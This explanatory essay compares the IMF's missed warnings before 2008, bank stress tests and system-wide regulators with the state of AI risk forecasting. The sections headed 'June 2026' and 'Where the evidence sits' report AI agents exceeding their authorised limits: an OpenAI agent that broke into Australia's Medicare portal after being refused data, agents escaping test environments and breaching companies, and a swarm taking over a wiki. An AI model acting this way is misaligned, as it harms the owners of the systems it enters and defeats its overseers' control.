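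The IMF also examined countries' financial systems in more depth through its Financial Sector Assessment Program. It repeatedly asked to examine the United States between 2004 and 2007, but the American authorities refused. An examination might not have helped. Britain agreed to a follow-up assessment in 2006. IMF staff noted that subprime lending and reliance on market funding had increased, but still described the British banking system as one of the strongest in the rich world.

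### Why nobody followed up

The evaluators divided the causes into weak analysis, organisational obstacles, poor internal governance and political constraints. They acknowledged that these overlap and that ranking them is a matter of judgement.

The main weakness in the IMF's analysis was groupthink, the tendency of a cohesive group to reason from shared assumptions without questioning them. Most IMF economists were macroeconomists with similar training. They believed market discipline would keep large financial firms out of serious trouble and that a crisis was unlikely in a rich country.

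The evaluators also found signs of intellectual capture, in which people who should check an authority come to share its views. IMF staff were sometimes in awe of American and British officials, who knew more about their own banks and employed many highly qualified economists. The evaluation's ten outside advisers, including William White, formerly of the BIS, were blunter. They wrote in the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Summary of Views of the Advisory Group* (2010) that it appeared to be a case of "complete intellectual capture".

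IMF staff relied heavily on models that left out most of finance. They made little use of balance sheets, which compare what people own with what they owe, and sometimes misread them by valuing assets at bubble prices. For example, a family with a $400,000 house and a $300,000 mortgage seems to have $100,000 in equity. If the price falls by 30 percent, to $280,000, the family owes $20,000 more than the house is worth. An analyst who uses only the $400,000 price will think the family is safe.

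IMF staff disputed part of this diagnosis in their formal response. They wrote that groupthink was "as much a description as an explanation". They also noted that most financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had missed the crisis, and that the people the evaluators praised for foresight were macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities. This is a good argument against expecting a more varied staff to solve the problem. It weakens the findings about organisation and incentives less, because those do not depend on what anyone had studied.

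One obstacle was that IMF staff rarely shared information or asked for advice outside their own units. Even the two world reports came from separate departments. The World Economic Outlook was once the IMF's only main report on the world, a former head of the division that wrote it explains on the website of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. After the Asian crisis of 1997, the IMF wanted stronger financial analysis and gave another department its own report. This change helped to separate the IMF's warnings from its headlines before the 2008 crisis.

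Many of the IMF's own economists did not read the warnings. Almost half of those who worked on particular countries said in a survey that they seldom or never used the Global Financial Stability Report. In a 2006 evaluation by the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, only 14 percent of senior staff reported that topics from the World Economic Outlook came up in talks with national authorities. Departments commented on each other's drafts, but usually too late for the authors to change much.

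The evaluators counted staff incentives as part of internal governance. Several senior staff told them that strong dissent could "ruin one's career", while nobody was penalised for repeating the accepted view, even if it turned out to be wrong. An economist who was fairly sure of a warning therefore still had good reason to keep quiet. The IMF also had three managing directors and an acting one during the period, and this turnover weakened management's oversight of senior staff.

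IMF staff reported no overt political pressure from the United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, to change the reports on the American economy, and the outside advisers accepted that there was no evidence of any. Some other large, rich countries did press for softer language, and one economist described the final meetings as negotiations over wording.

A few governments asked the IMF to replace members of the teams that reported on them. These requests were rare, but staff throughout the IMF knew about them. A few cases can discourage many people from speaking up, and the dismissals at OpenAI raise the same concern.

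The evaluators concluded that politics was not a major cause, with the possible exception of self-censorship. Biagio Bossone, who contributed to the evaluation but wrote in a personal capacity on VoxEU, thought American influence went further, shaping how IMF economists saw finance. These explanations are hard to distinguish using documents alone, because an economist who sincerely agrees with the Federal Reserve and one who is afraid to contradict it will write much the same report. The interviews suggest that the IMF had both kinds of economist.

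Reviewers had identified these problems well before 2007. In 1995, a review after Mexico's crisis found that the IMF's culture did not encourage frank discussion of risks. Reviews in 1999, 2001 and 2005 called for closer links between the IMF's work on finance and its work on the wider economy, and the 2005 review also criticised the silos. The problems persisted even though the IMF changed leaders several times over this period. The error is therefore a better example of a structural blind spot than most, because reviewers had traced it to the organisation before it did its worst damage.

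### Data that staff already had

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office rejected a lack of data as a core reason the IMF missed the danger. Staff had figures on credit growth, leverage, risky mortgages and household debt, but ignored or misread many of them. In April 2008 they produced their $1 trillion estimate of losses without any additional access to data. They had also warned emerging economies, and praised the way securitisation spread risk, despite poor data.

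Staff, supported by many Board members, disagreed here too. They argued that supervisors had withheld information on important banks, and that better data could have shown whether securitisation was spreading risk or concentrating it. That is probably true, but staff did not know where the risk had gone, so they had no grounds for telling members it was safely dispersed.

The IMF's teams in rich countries usually received the information they requested. The IMF's evaluators doubted that the teams would have known what to do with more, because they had no good way to connect trouble at a bank with trouble in the economy. This matters for AI evaluators, who have spent much of 2026 negotiating for more access to laboratories.

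### Reforms and their results

In 2009, at the request of the G20 group of large economies, the IMF began the Early Warning Exercise with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation. Twice a year, the two organisations confidentially brief about 50 finance ministers and central bank governors on events that are unlikely but would be very damaging. The IMF also added rich countries to the Vulnerability Exercise. In 2010 it made financial assessments compulsory every five years for the 25 most important financial centres, including the United States, and later extended the list to 29.

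The evaluators wanted the IMF to go further by creating a separate unit to study extreme risks and by erring towards too many warnings about the largest economies. Staff thought the new exercises already did the unit's job. They also feared that economists would start listing risks as a matter of routine, which would produce more false alarms and make members less likely to listen. That fear is reasonable, since officials had already complained about long lists of risks without priorities.

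A 2014 evaluation by the IMF Independent Evaluation Office found some progress in breaking down the silos. Lamdany, Takagi and colleagues (2019) made the fullest assessment in *IMF Financial Surveillance*. They found that the IMF had substantially improved its work on finance, though no major crisis had yet tested the reforms. Its staff of financial specialists had more than tripled in a decade, to about 90. Yet only about 15 percent of the country reports they examined fully discussed how finance and the wider economy affect each other. They thought the share would have been much lower ten years earlier.

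A tight budget was one reason for the slow progress. The department responsible for finance had far more to do than in the mid-2000s, but its budget was about the same. It could send someone on only half of the missions to the 29 financial centres.

The compulsory assessments also have gaps. Many national officials told Lamdany and colleagues that an assessment can go out of date within two years. On a five-year cycle, a country assessed in early 2003 would not have been assessed again until 2008, after the whole subprime boom. The IMF chooses the 29 financial systems by their size and their links with others, not by how much danger they are in. Iceland was not on the list in 2019. Lamdany and colleagues suggested keeping the assessments compulsory for only the five largest systems and choosing the rest partly by risk. That would free staff for countries in trouble, but it would rely on the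 IMF to recognise them, which it failed to do with Iceland.

The IMF still struggled with public warnings. Lamdany and colleagues found that the Global Financial Stability Report had missed several risks until after they caused trouble. These included the turmoil of May 2013, when investors reacted badly to signs that the Federal Reserve would reduce its support for the economy, and the effects of falling commodity prices in 2014–15.

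IMF staff discussed the risk of the May 2013 market turmoil a month before it happened, in the confidential Early Warning Exercise. Fewer than a third of member countries had direct access to those presentations. The others had to rely on the public report, which did not cover the risk until markets had already reacted.

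## What forecasts of AI harm can and cannot show

The IMF confidentially briefs finance ministers on disasters that may never happen. People who forecast AI harm also consider such disasters, and they usually assign them probabilities. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about several possible AI disasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert saw a 62 percent chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70 percent and the public 35 percent. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters thought it was as likely to come by 2035 as later. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

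The panel also considered a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes more than 10 percent of all people to die within five years. The institute asked for separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's forecasts.

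| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

### How an error about capabilities becomes an error about risk

A single figure for 2100 also depends on how likely rapid progress is. Suppose progress will be either slow, with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or rapid, with a 10 percent risk. If rapid progress has a 20 percent chance, the overall risk is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.6 percent. If it has a 60 percent chance, the overall risk is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2, or 6.8 percent. The estimate nearly doubles even though the risk in each scenario stays the same.

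This is only an illustration, since progress could fall between the two scenarios and the medians of a large group don't combine as neatly as one person's answers. But it does show that underestimating progress would lead to underestimating risk, provided that faster progress is more dangerous. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that it is, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI capabilities since 2022, so risk estimates that rely on their forecasts are probably too low.

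The panel's survey asked experts what percentage of panel members would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched what had happened. In 2025 the panel's organisers reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030. Critics soon noticed that the survey had not asked for that probability.

The answers to these two questions can differ a good deal. A forecaster might see a 20 percent chance of rapid progress, and expect 80 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15 percent if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the panel's vote would then be 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 15, or 28 percent, which is 8 points above the chance she gives rapid progress. Some members probably answered the simpler question by mistake, and at least one superforecaster admitted doing so, so nobody can now be sure what the 23 percent means.

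The organisers corrected their report, which now gives the figure as the expected share of panel members. Their defence of the design is reasonable. They argue that people may well disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so the institute needs some way to settle the question if it wants to score anyone, and they trust a whole panel's verdict more than any one member's. Some questions depend on far fewer people. One in the 2022 tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute will resolve in 2030, asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In either case, the people whose views settle the question may still misjudge AI in 2030 in the same way as the forecasters, and so cause wrong forecasts to be scored as correct.

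Wording can matter even more when the probabilities are small. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent among people who answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when respondents gave a "1 in X" chance and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Panel members are more used to probabilities than most people, but a figure like 0.08 percent still deserves less trust than its two decimal places suggest.

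### Why nobody can score the largest risks

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute spent eight weeks trying to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI. It brought together 11 people who were worried about the technology's dangers and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts in the field, recommended by the project's funder or by people in the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI.

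Two groups, one worried about AI and one sceptical, forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. By the end of the study, the worried group's median was 20 percent and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. The institute that ran the study chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about opinion in general. The gap is interesting because it was so hard to close.

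Waiting for the outcome would hardly help show which group is right. Suppose someone gives the two groups an equal chance of being right, and the century then ends safely. The sceptics had given that outcome a probability of 99.88 percent and the worried group 80 percent. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, after 77 years the chance that the sceptics were right would have risen only from 50 percent to 99.88 ÷ (99.88 + 80), or about 56 percent. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to check the forecasts.

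Another approach is to trust the people with the best record on short-term questions. The institute tested this with the 38 settled questions from its 2022 tournament. Participants' accuracy on them had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. But 38 questions give only a rough measure of skill, so the institute could have missed a modest link. For now, short-term accuracy is not a basis for choosing which forecasts for 2100 to believe.

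As a third approach, participants in the 2023 project looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, reduce a typical disagreement of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5 percent.

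The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed so much. They largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important fields of mental work.

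The two groups disagreed more about what would follow, and when. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that shapes the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group put the chance of severe harm to humanity from AI in that period at 40 percent, and the sceptics put it at 30 percent.

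The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption has led to poor forecasts of AI capabilities since 2022, which is a reason to give it less weight here. But a forecaster who is right about the speed of progress can still be wrong about its consequences. The worried group also relied on claims that benchmark scores cannot test, such as how often AI systems will develop goals that lead to human extinction.

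Governments may not need to settle the argument before they act. Several sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One thought a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25 percent chance.

### What two tests did to the biological forecasts

Researchers can test some of the many steps that lead to a disaster without waiting for one to happen. They have done this most thoroughly for biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people.

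The median expert's answer was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030. Within months of the survey, researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched such a team by April 2025.

These answers imply that the risk was already five times as high as the experts had thought, but only if the model's test score reflects how much it helps people in the real world, which nobody had measured. A model may score well by answering difficult questions about laboratory work and still not enable a beginner to do that work.

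*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a direct test of the link, run from June to August 2025. In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models with the companies' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group.

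So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results also suggested that the models helped somewhat. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members completed the step. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI multiplied a beginner's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

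The trial is therefore good evidence that these models did not make such work easy for beginners, but weak evidence that they made no difference. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. But the trial tested models from mid-2025, and the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, helped fund the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over it.

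Before the results came out, 77 forecasters predicted them. The table shows some of their median predictions, which *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compared with the outcome.

| Share completing the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' prediction | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' prediction | 12% | 27% |
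| Virologists' prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the laboratory work and made the worst predictions, perhaps because people who have mastered a skill forget how hard it was to learn. Only 17 virologists took part, so the comparison is noisy. Superforecasters did best, although they too expected AI to double the success rate. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, experts did better than superforecasters on questions about AI.

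Forecasters in biology thus underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. Correcting only the first error would have produced an estimate of risk that was too high. Lehman's analysts predicted the consequences of an event they thought unlikely, whereas forecasters in biology know that the capability has arrived but don't know what will follow from it.

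The risk estimates barely changed. Parry and colleagues first surveyed their group after o3 had matched the virologists, yet the group's median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 percent, the same as the earlier experts' baseline. The two groups were different people answering slightly different questions, so this is only weak evidence that forecasters don't always follow their own conditional forecasts. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 percent.

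That small change is sensible because one trial of models that soon go out of date is limited evidence about 2028. The group said its median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7 percent if a new trial found that 25 percent of beginners succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. But it expected only 7 percent of beginners using AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Anyone who repeats the trial can check those predictions, but not the estimate of an outbreak.

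### Harm that leaves a record

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts biology with cybersecurity. Cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of records of breaches and software flaws, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened.

Forecasters of AI harm therefore have a rare chance to check their work every year in the case of cybercrime. The institute's panel predicted cybercrime losses reported to the FBI. These came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The panel's median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

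If losses kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $84 billion in 2031. The median expert forecast less than that even in a world of rapid AI progress, and so expected growth to slow. That may be right, though forecasters of AI capabilities also assumed that growth would slow and were wrong. The FBI's total also includes many crimes unrelated to AI, so even an accurate forecast would not show how much harm AI had caused.

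### June 2026

The US export-control order of 12 June, issued two days after the panel's survey closed, shows how forecasting questions can leave out things that matter. The panel had given a 25 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50 percent chance that one would do so by 2030. The order suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

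The order did not count under the institute's rules because Anthropic had already released the models. The rules have to be strict, or forecasters could argue about the answer for years. Some panel members had predicted that governments would regulate the use of models and not their release, which fits what happened. But anyone who used the question to find out whether governments would intervene against a powerful model would have got a misleading "no". A broader question can avoid this problem if a panel judges the outcome, but the answer will be less exact.

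A week later, an AI agent at OpenAI broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get unpublished data from another health agency, turned to Medicare's statistics portal, and found a way in. The table combines that timeline with the date of the public announcement, which comes from ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

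| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at the government agency see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
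| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

The delay had several causes. OpenAI seems to have found the breach only when it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then took about four more weeks to tell the agency, and the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable. OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend. That month it had introduced a new framework for investigating and disclosing such cases.

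The direct damage was small. The portal held aggregate statistics, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. An incident like this is far below the panel's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion, so it would not affect the answer to that question. But it is useful evidence about the danger. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, pointed out that nobody had asked the agent to get past the barrier. It did so after the system denied it information.

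Like the Medicare breach, another case came out late. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees.

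### Where the evidence sits

Evidence about AI is scattered, just as the IMF's evidence was split between its two main reports. Laboratories and research groups publish capability results, forecasting organisations publish estimates of harm, and companies hold most of the records of what their own systems have done.

Researchers have tried to connect capabilities with harm. The institute's panel gave separate forecasts of harm for slow and rapid progress, and Parry and colleagues tied estimates of an outbreak to the results of a laboratory trial. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a more general method, which breaks a possible attack into steps. Experts estimate how much AI at each level of ability would change the numbers at each step, discuss their reasons and then revise their estimates, a procedure meant to reduce overconfidence. Language models also take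 part as simulated experts.

These methods make the reasoning visible, so a critic can object to one number rather than only the total, but they don't show whether the numbers are right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, lists checking such estimates against reality as an unsolved problem. It adds that groups of human experts disagree, so the standard for judging simulated experts is also uncertain. The simulated experts may also repeat human errors, as AI forecasters seem to do on questions about AI.

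Incident records are much harder to connect with anything else. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor with an entry on OpenAI's agents escaping from their test environments and breaching companies including Hugging Face. The entry, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), is a partly AI-generated summary of press coverage. A monitor that relies on the press could not have included the Medicare breach before September.

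The office of US Representative Casar wrote to OpenAI asking for much of the missing information: how often the company's models had exceeded their authorised limits in the past year, how many of those cases it had disclosed to anyone, and what level of danger it had assigned to the models involved. With all three answers, a forecaster could begin to compare how capable a model is with how often it misbehaves.

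The letter also quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that earlier incidents occurred during "training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026". The company had declined to describe or count these incidents. The panel answered its questions about AI harm between mid-May and 10 June, so some of the most relevant evidence may have existed inside OpenAI while the experts were making their forecasts. The panel had no way to see that evidence, unlike the IMF's economists, who had most of the figures they needed and overlooked them.

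Forecasters could learn faster from incidents than from catastrophes, because incidents are common enough to count every year. But the count would depend heavily on how hard each company looks. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old records, and a company that never searched would appear to have safer models.

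## Stress tests and system-wide watchdogs after 2008

For six years before the crisis, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to pass a quarterly government stress test, a calculation of what each company would lose in a specified bad scenario. Both reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters. In September 2008 the government took them over as insolvent, and they later received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

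After the crisis, regulators made stress tests a central tool for supervising large banks. In a stress test, the regulator decides how bad a recession a bank should be able to survive, without having to predict one. That avoids one source of error, but several others remain.

### How a stress test works

The regulator first writes a scenario. The American scenario for 2026 applied to 32 large banks and had unemployment rising to 10 percent and house prices falling by about 30 percent, according to Particle.news' *Fed Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Scenarios, Freezes Capital Buffers Until 2027*. Models then estimate how much each bank would lose on each kind of asset and how much it would still earn. The regulator subtracts the losses from the bank's capital, adds the earnings, and compares the result with a minimum.

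The table follows an invented bank with $100 billion of assets and $10 billion of capital, which is the owners' own money.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Capital at the start | $10 billion |
| Losses on $40 billion of mortgages, at 5% | −$2 billion |
| Losses on $30 billion of business loans, at 10% | −$3 billion |
| Losses on $30 billion of government bonds | None |
| Earnings during the scenario | +$2 billion |
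| Capital at the end | $7 billion |
| Assets at the end | $97 billion |
| Capital as a share of assets | 7.2% |

The bank's ratio falls from 10 to 7.2 percent, so it passes a test with a minimum of 4.5 percent. Real tests give safer assets less weight, but the arithmetic is otherwise similar.

In the United States, the result also determines how much capital the bank must hold in normal times. Particle.news' *Fed sets final bank by bank capital requirements effective Oct 1* explains that each large bank needs the 4.5 percent minimum plus a stress capital buffer of at least 2.5 percent, and the largest need more. Ignoring dividends, the invented bank, which lost 2.8 points, would need 4.5 plus 2.8, or 7.3 percent.

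### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

A small agency, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), took almost a decade to develop the test for the two mortgage companies. Observers called the test "state of the art". In a 2002 paper published by Fannie Mae, three prominent economists concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero".

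Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated its default model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it while the rule was in force, although lending practices changed a great deal. During the crisis, borrowers defaulted four to five times as often as the model predicted.

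The three economists then calculated what a better-maintained model would have predicted. The law required the companies to hold capital equal to at least 0.45 percent of the loans they guaranteed. The table shows when each version of the model would first have predicted losses above that minimum under OFHEO's own house-price scenario.

| Model | Losses first exceed the minimum | Predicted losses when the government took over |
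|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| The same model, re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables | Second quarter of 2007 | 3.7% |

The original model therefore gave its first warning in the quarter when the companies failed. The economists chose the extra variables, such as local house prices and unemployment, after the crash, so hindsight may have influenced their choice. Re-estimating the original model with newer data would have required no hindsight and would have produced the warning three quarters earlier.

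OFHEO's scenario was also too mild. It copied the path of house prices in the states around Texas from 1984 to 1993, when they fell 11 percent. In the crisis, prices across the country fell about 18 percent on OFHEO's own index. Frame and colleagues don't fault the agency for this, because almost nobody expected so large a fall, and a test severe enough to rule out every failure could cost more than it saves. They are more critical of the timing, because prices in the scenario rose slightly for the first two and a half years, when new loans are most likely to default. A test using the actual path of prices and the best model would have shown the danger in late 2006, almost two years before the takeover.

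The test also covered only loans the companies already had. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so an earlier test could not include them. A government audit office had advised OFHEO against adding future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative. That was true, but leaving them out amounted to assuming the companies would stop lending.

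An earlier warning might not have saved the two companies. To raise capital quickly, they would probably have had to lend less or charge more, which could have made the housing crash worse.

OFHEO had strong reasons not to change its model. A 1992 law required the agency to publish the test in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it, and to invite comments on the rule. OFHEO printed every equation and parameter, so any significant change meant another long public process. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could also punish the agency through their allies in Congress, which set its budget every year. In 2005, after OFHEO had investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, the agency's initial budget withheld the money until its director was replaced.

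### The test of 2009

In February 2009, while investors still doubted that the largest American banks were solvent, the government began testing 19 of them at the same time. The tests were meant to show how much capital each bank needed to keep lending even if the downturn became worse than expected. *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Bernanke, 2009), released with the results on 7 May, reports that these banks held two thirds of the banking system's assets and that more than 150 examiners, economists and other specialists worked on the review.

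According to press reports that beSpacific, a legal news site, collected that day, the 19 banks could lose up to $599 billion in the bad scenario, and ten of them needed a total of $75 billion in additional capital.

Many officials and researchers think the test restored confidence. In 2008 creditors could not tell which banks held the losses, and now they had an estimate for each one. Frame and colleagues consider it critical to the test's success that banks could get the missing capital from the Treasury if they could not raise it from investors. Without such a backstop, a regulator who announces that a bank is short of capital may start a run on it, and so has a reason not to find a shortfall.

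European regulators had no comparable common fund to back their July 2010 test. Ireland's two largest banks passed it, and four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Still, nobody can isolate the effect of the American test, because the government was also supporting banks in several other ways and share prices had been recovering since March 2009.

### Who was supposed to look at the whole system

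A stress test of one bank does not show what happens when several are in trouble together. Besley and Hennessy told the Queen in 2009 that nobody was responsible for adding up the risks. That December they held a second forum on how the British government could spot the next crisis, and they reported the discussion to her on 8 February 2010.

Before the crisis, Britain already had a committee, run jointly by the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, whose job one participant described as "to spot risk coming down the track and act upon it". The committee failed to do either. In 2005 it rehearsed the failure of a bank, but the new law needed to handle such a failure was not a priority and was not passed.

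Warnings had also come from unexpected parts of the government. In 2003 a Ministry of Defence research centre wrote that economic shocks would spread more widely as countries became more connected. In 2006 the government's Horizon-Scanning Centre described how securitisation and derivatives were growing faster than regulators could follow. No institution put these warnings together. The Bank of England produced a monthly briefing on world risks but kept it inside the building because it feared that a leak would cause the crisis the briefing described.

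The forum considered a regular summary drawn from all these sources. Nobody volunteered to lead the work, and officials complained that ministers found the subject too gloomy or too remote. Besley and Hennessy therefore suggested that the Queen herself ask the Cabinet Office for a monthly summary, since officials could hardly refuse her. But she could not have acted on it, so the main problem would have remained unsolved.

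The UK Parliament gave the job of system-wide oversight to a new body, the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) at the Bank of England. The United States and the European Union created similar bodies. All three practise macroprudential policy, which is regulation aimed at the stability of the whole financial system and not only of single firms, but their powers differ greatly.

| Body | What it can require | What it can only recommend |
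|---|---|---|
| UK Financial Policy Committee | An extra capital buffer for banks; limits on bank leverage and risky mortgages, through the regulators | Almost any other action, by regulators, the Treasury or others |
| US Financial Stability Oversight Council | Federal Reserve supervision of a large financial company that is not a bank | Stricter rules from other agencies |
| European Systemic Risk Board | Nothing | Action by EU and national authorities, which must comply or explain why not |

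The FPC can raise banks' extra capital buffer during a boom, when they can afford it, and lower it in a crisis so that they can absorb losses without cutting lending.

The Treasury secretary chairs the American council, which consists mainly of the heads of existing agencies. The council designated four companies, including AIG, for Federal Reserve supervision. The insurer MetLife overturned its designation in court in 2016, and by late 2018 the council had released the other three. This power, the council's strongest, has therefore depended on whether the government of the day wanted to use it and could defend its use in court.

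### March 2020

The pandemic was the first severe test of the new system. In March 2020 investors everywhere wanted cash, and some even sold US government bonds, normally the easiest securities to sell. Hedge funds that had bought these bonds with borrowed money had to sell too. The Federal Reserve bought about $1 trillion of the bonds in roughly a month to keep the market working.

Investors also ran from money market funds, as they had in 2008. Regulators had known about this risk for more than a decade and had tried to fix it, but the fix was badly designed. Rules adopted in 2014 allowed certain funds to charge for withdrawals or suspend them once their most liquid assets fell below 30 percent of the total. This gave investors a reason to leave before a fund reached that level, so the rules may have made the run worse. The Federal Reserve had to rescue the funds for the second time in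 12 years. The hedge funds' borrowing had also attracted attention, but much of it lay outside the perimeter, the set of firms and activities that bank regulators control.

The banks did much better. No large American or British bank failed, even though American unemployment reached almost 15 percent in April, well above the 10 percent assumed in that year's stress test. The FPC had cut its extra buffer from 1 percent to zero on 11 March.

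The banks' survival of the pandemic is good evidence against the idea that better foresight is the lesson of 2008. No bank regulator had designed a test around a pandemic. The banks survived because they had more capital, which absorbs losses whatever causes them. Since the financial crisis, large American banks have raised their common equity from about 5 percent of risk-weighted assets to 12 percent or more, according to a 2025 speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, described in GARP (2026).

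The objection is mostly right, and it is consistent with Bernanke's argument that regulators should reduce vulnerabilities rather than guess triggers. But 2020 was an imperfect test of bank capital because Congress approved about $2 trillion of support in March alone, which helped households and companies keep paying their debts. The Federal Reserve was unsure enough about the outcome to stop large banks from buying back shares that summer and to limit their dividends. If the government had done less, the banks would have needed to use much more of their capital.

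Capital also protects only the firms that have to hold it, and only against losses that the rules count. The next two shocks came from firms or losses that the rules left out.

### British pension funds in 2022

British pension schemes owe payments decades into the future. When interest rates fall, the schemes need more money today to cover those payments, so many hold long-term government bonds, known as gilts, which gain value when rates fall. To offset more of the risk with less money, schemes borrowed against their gilts through specialised funds, a strategy called liability-driven investment.

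Suppose a fund buys £100 of gilts with £40 of its own money and £60 of borrowed money. If interest rates rise by a percentage point, a long-term gilt can lose about 20 percent of its value. The fund's gilts would then be worth £80, and its own stake would halve to £20. Its lenders would want more collateral, so it would have to get cash from the pension schemes that invest in it or sell gilts.

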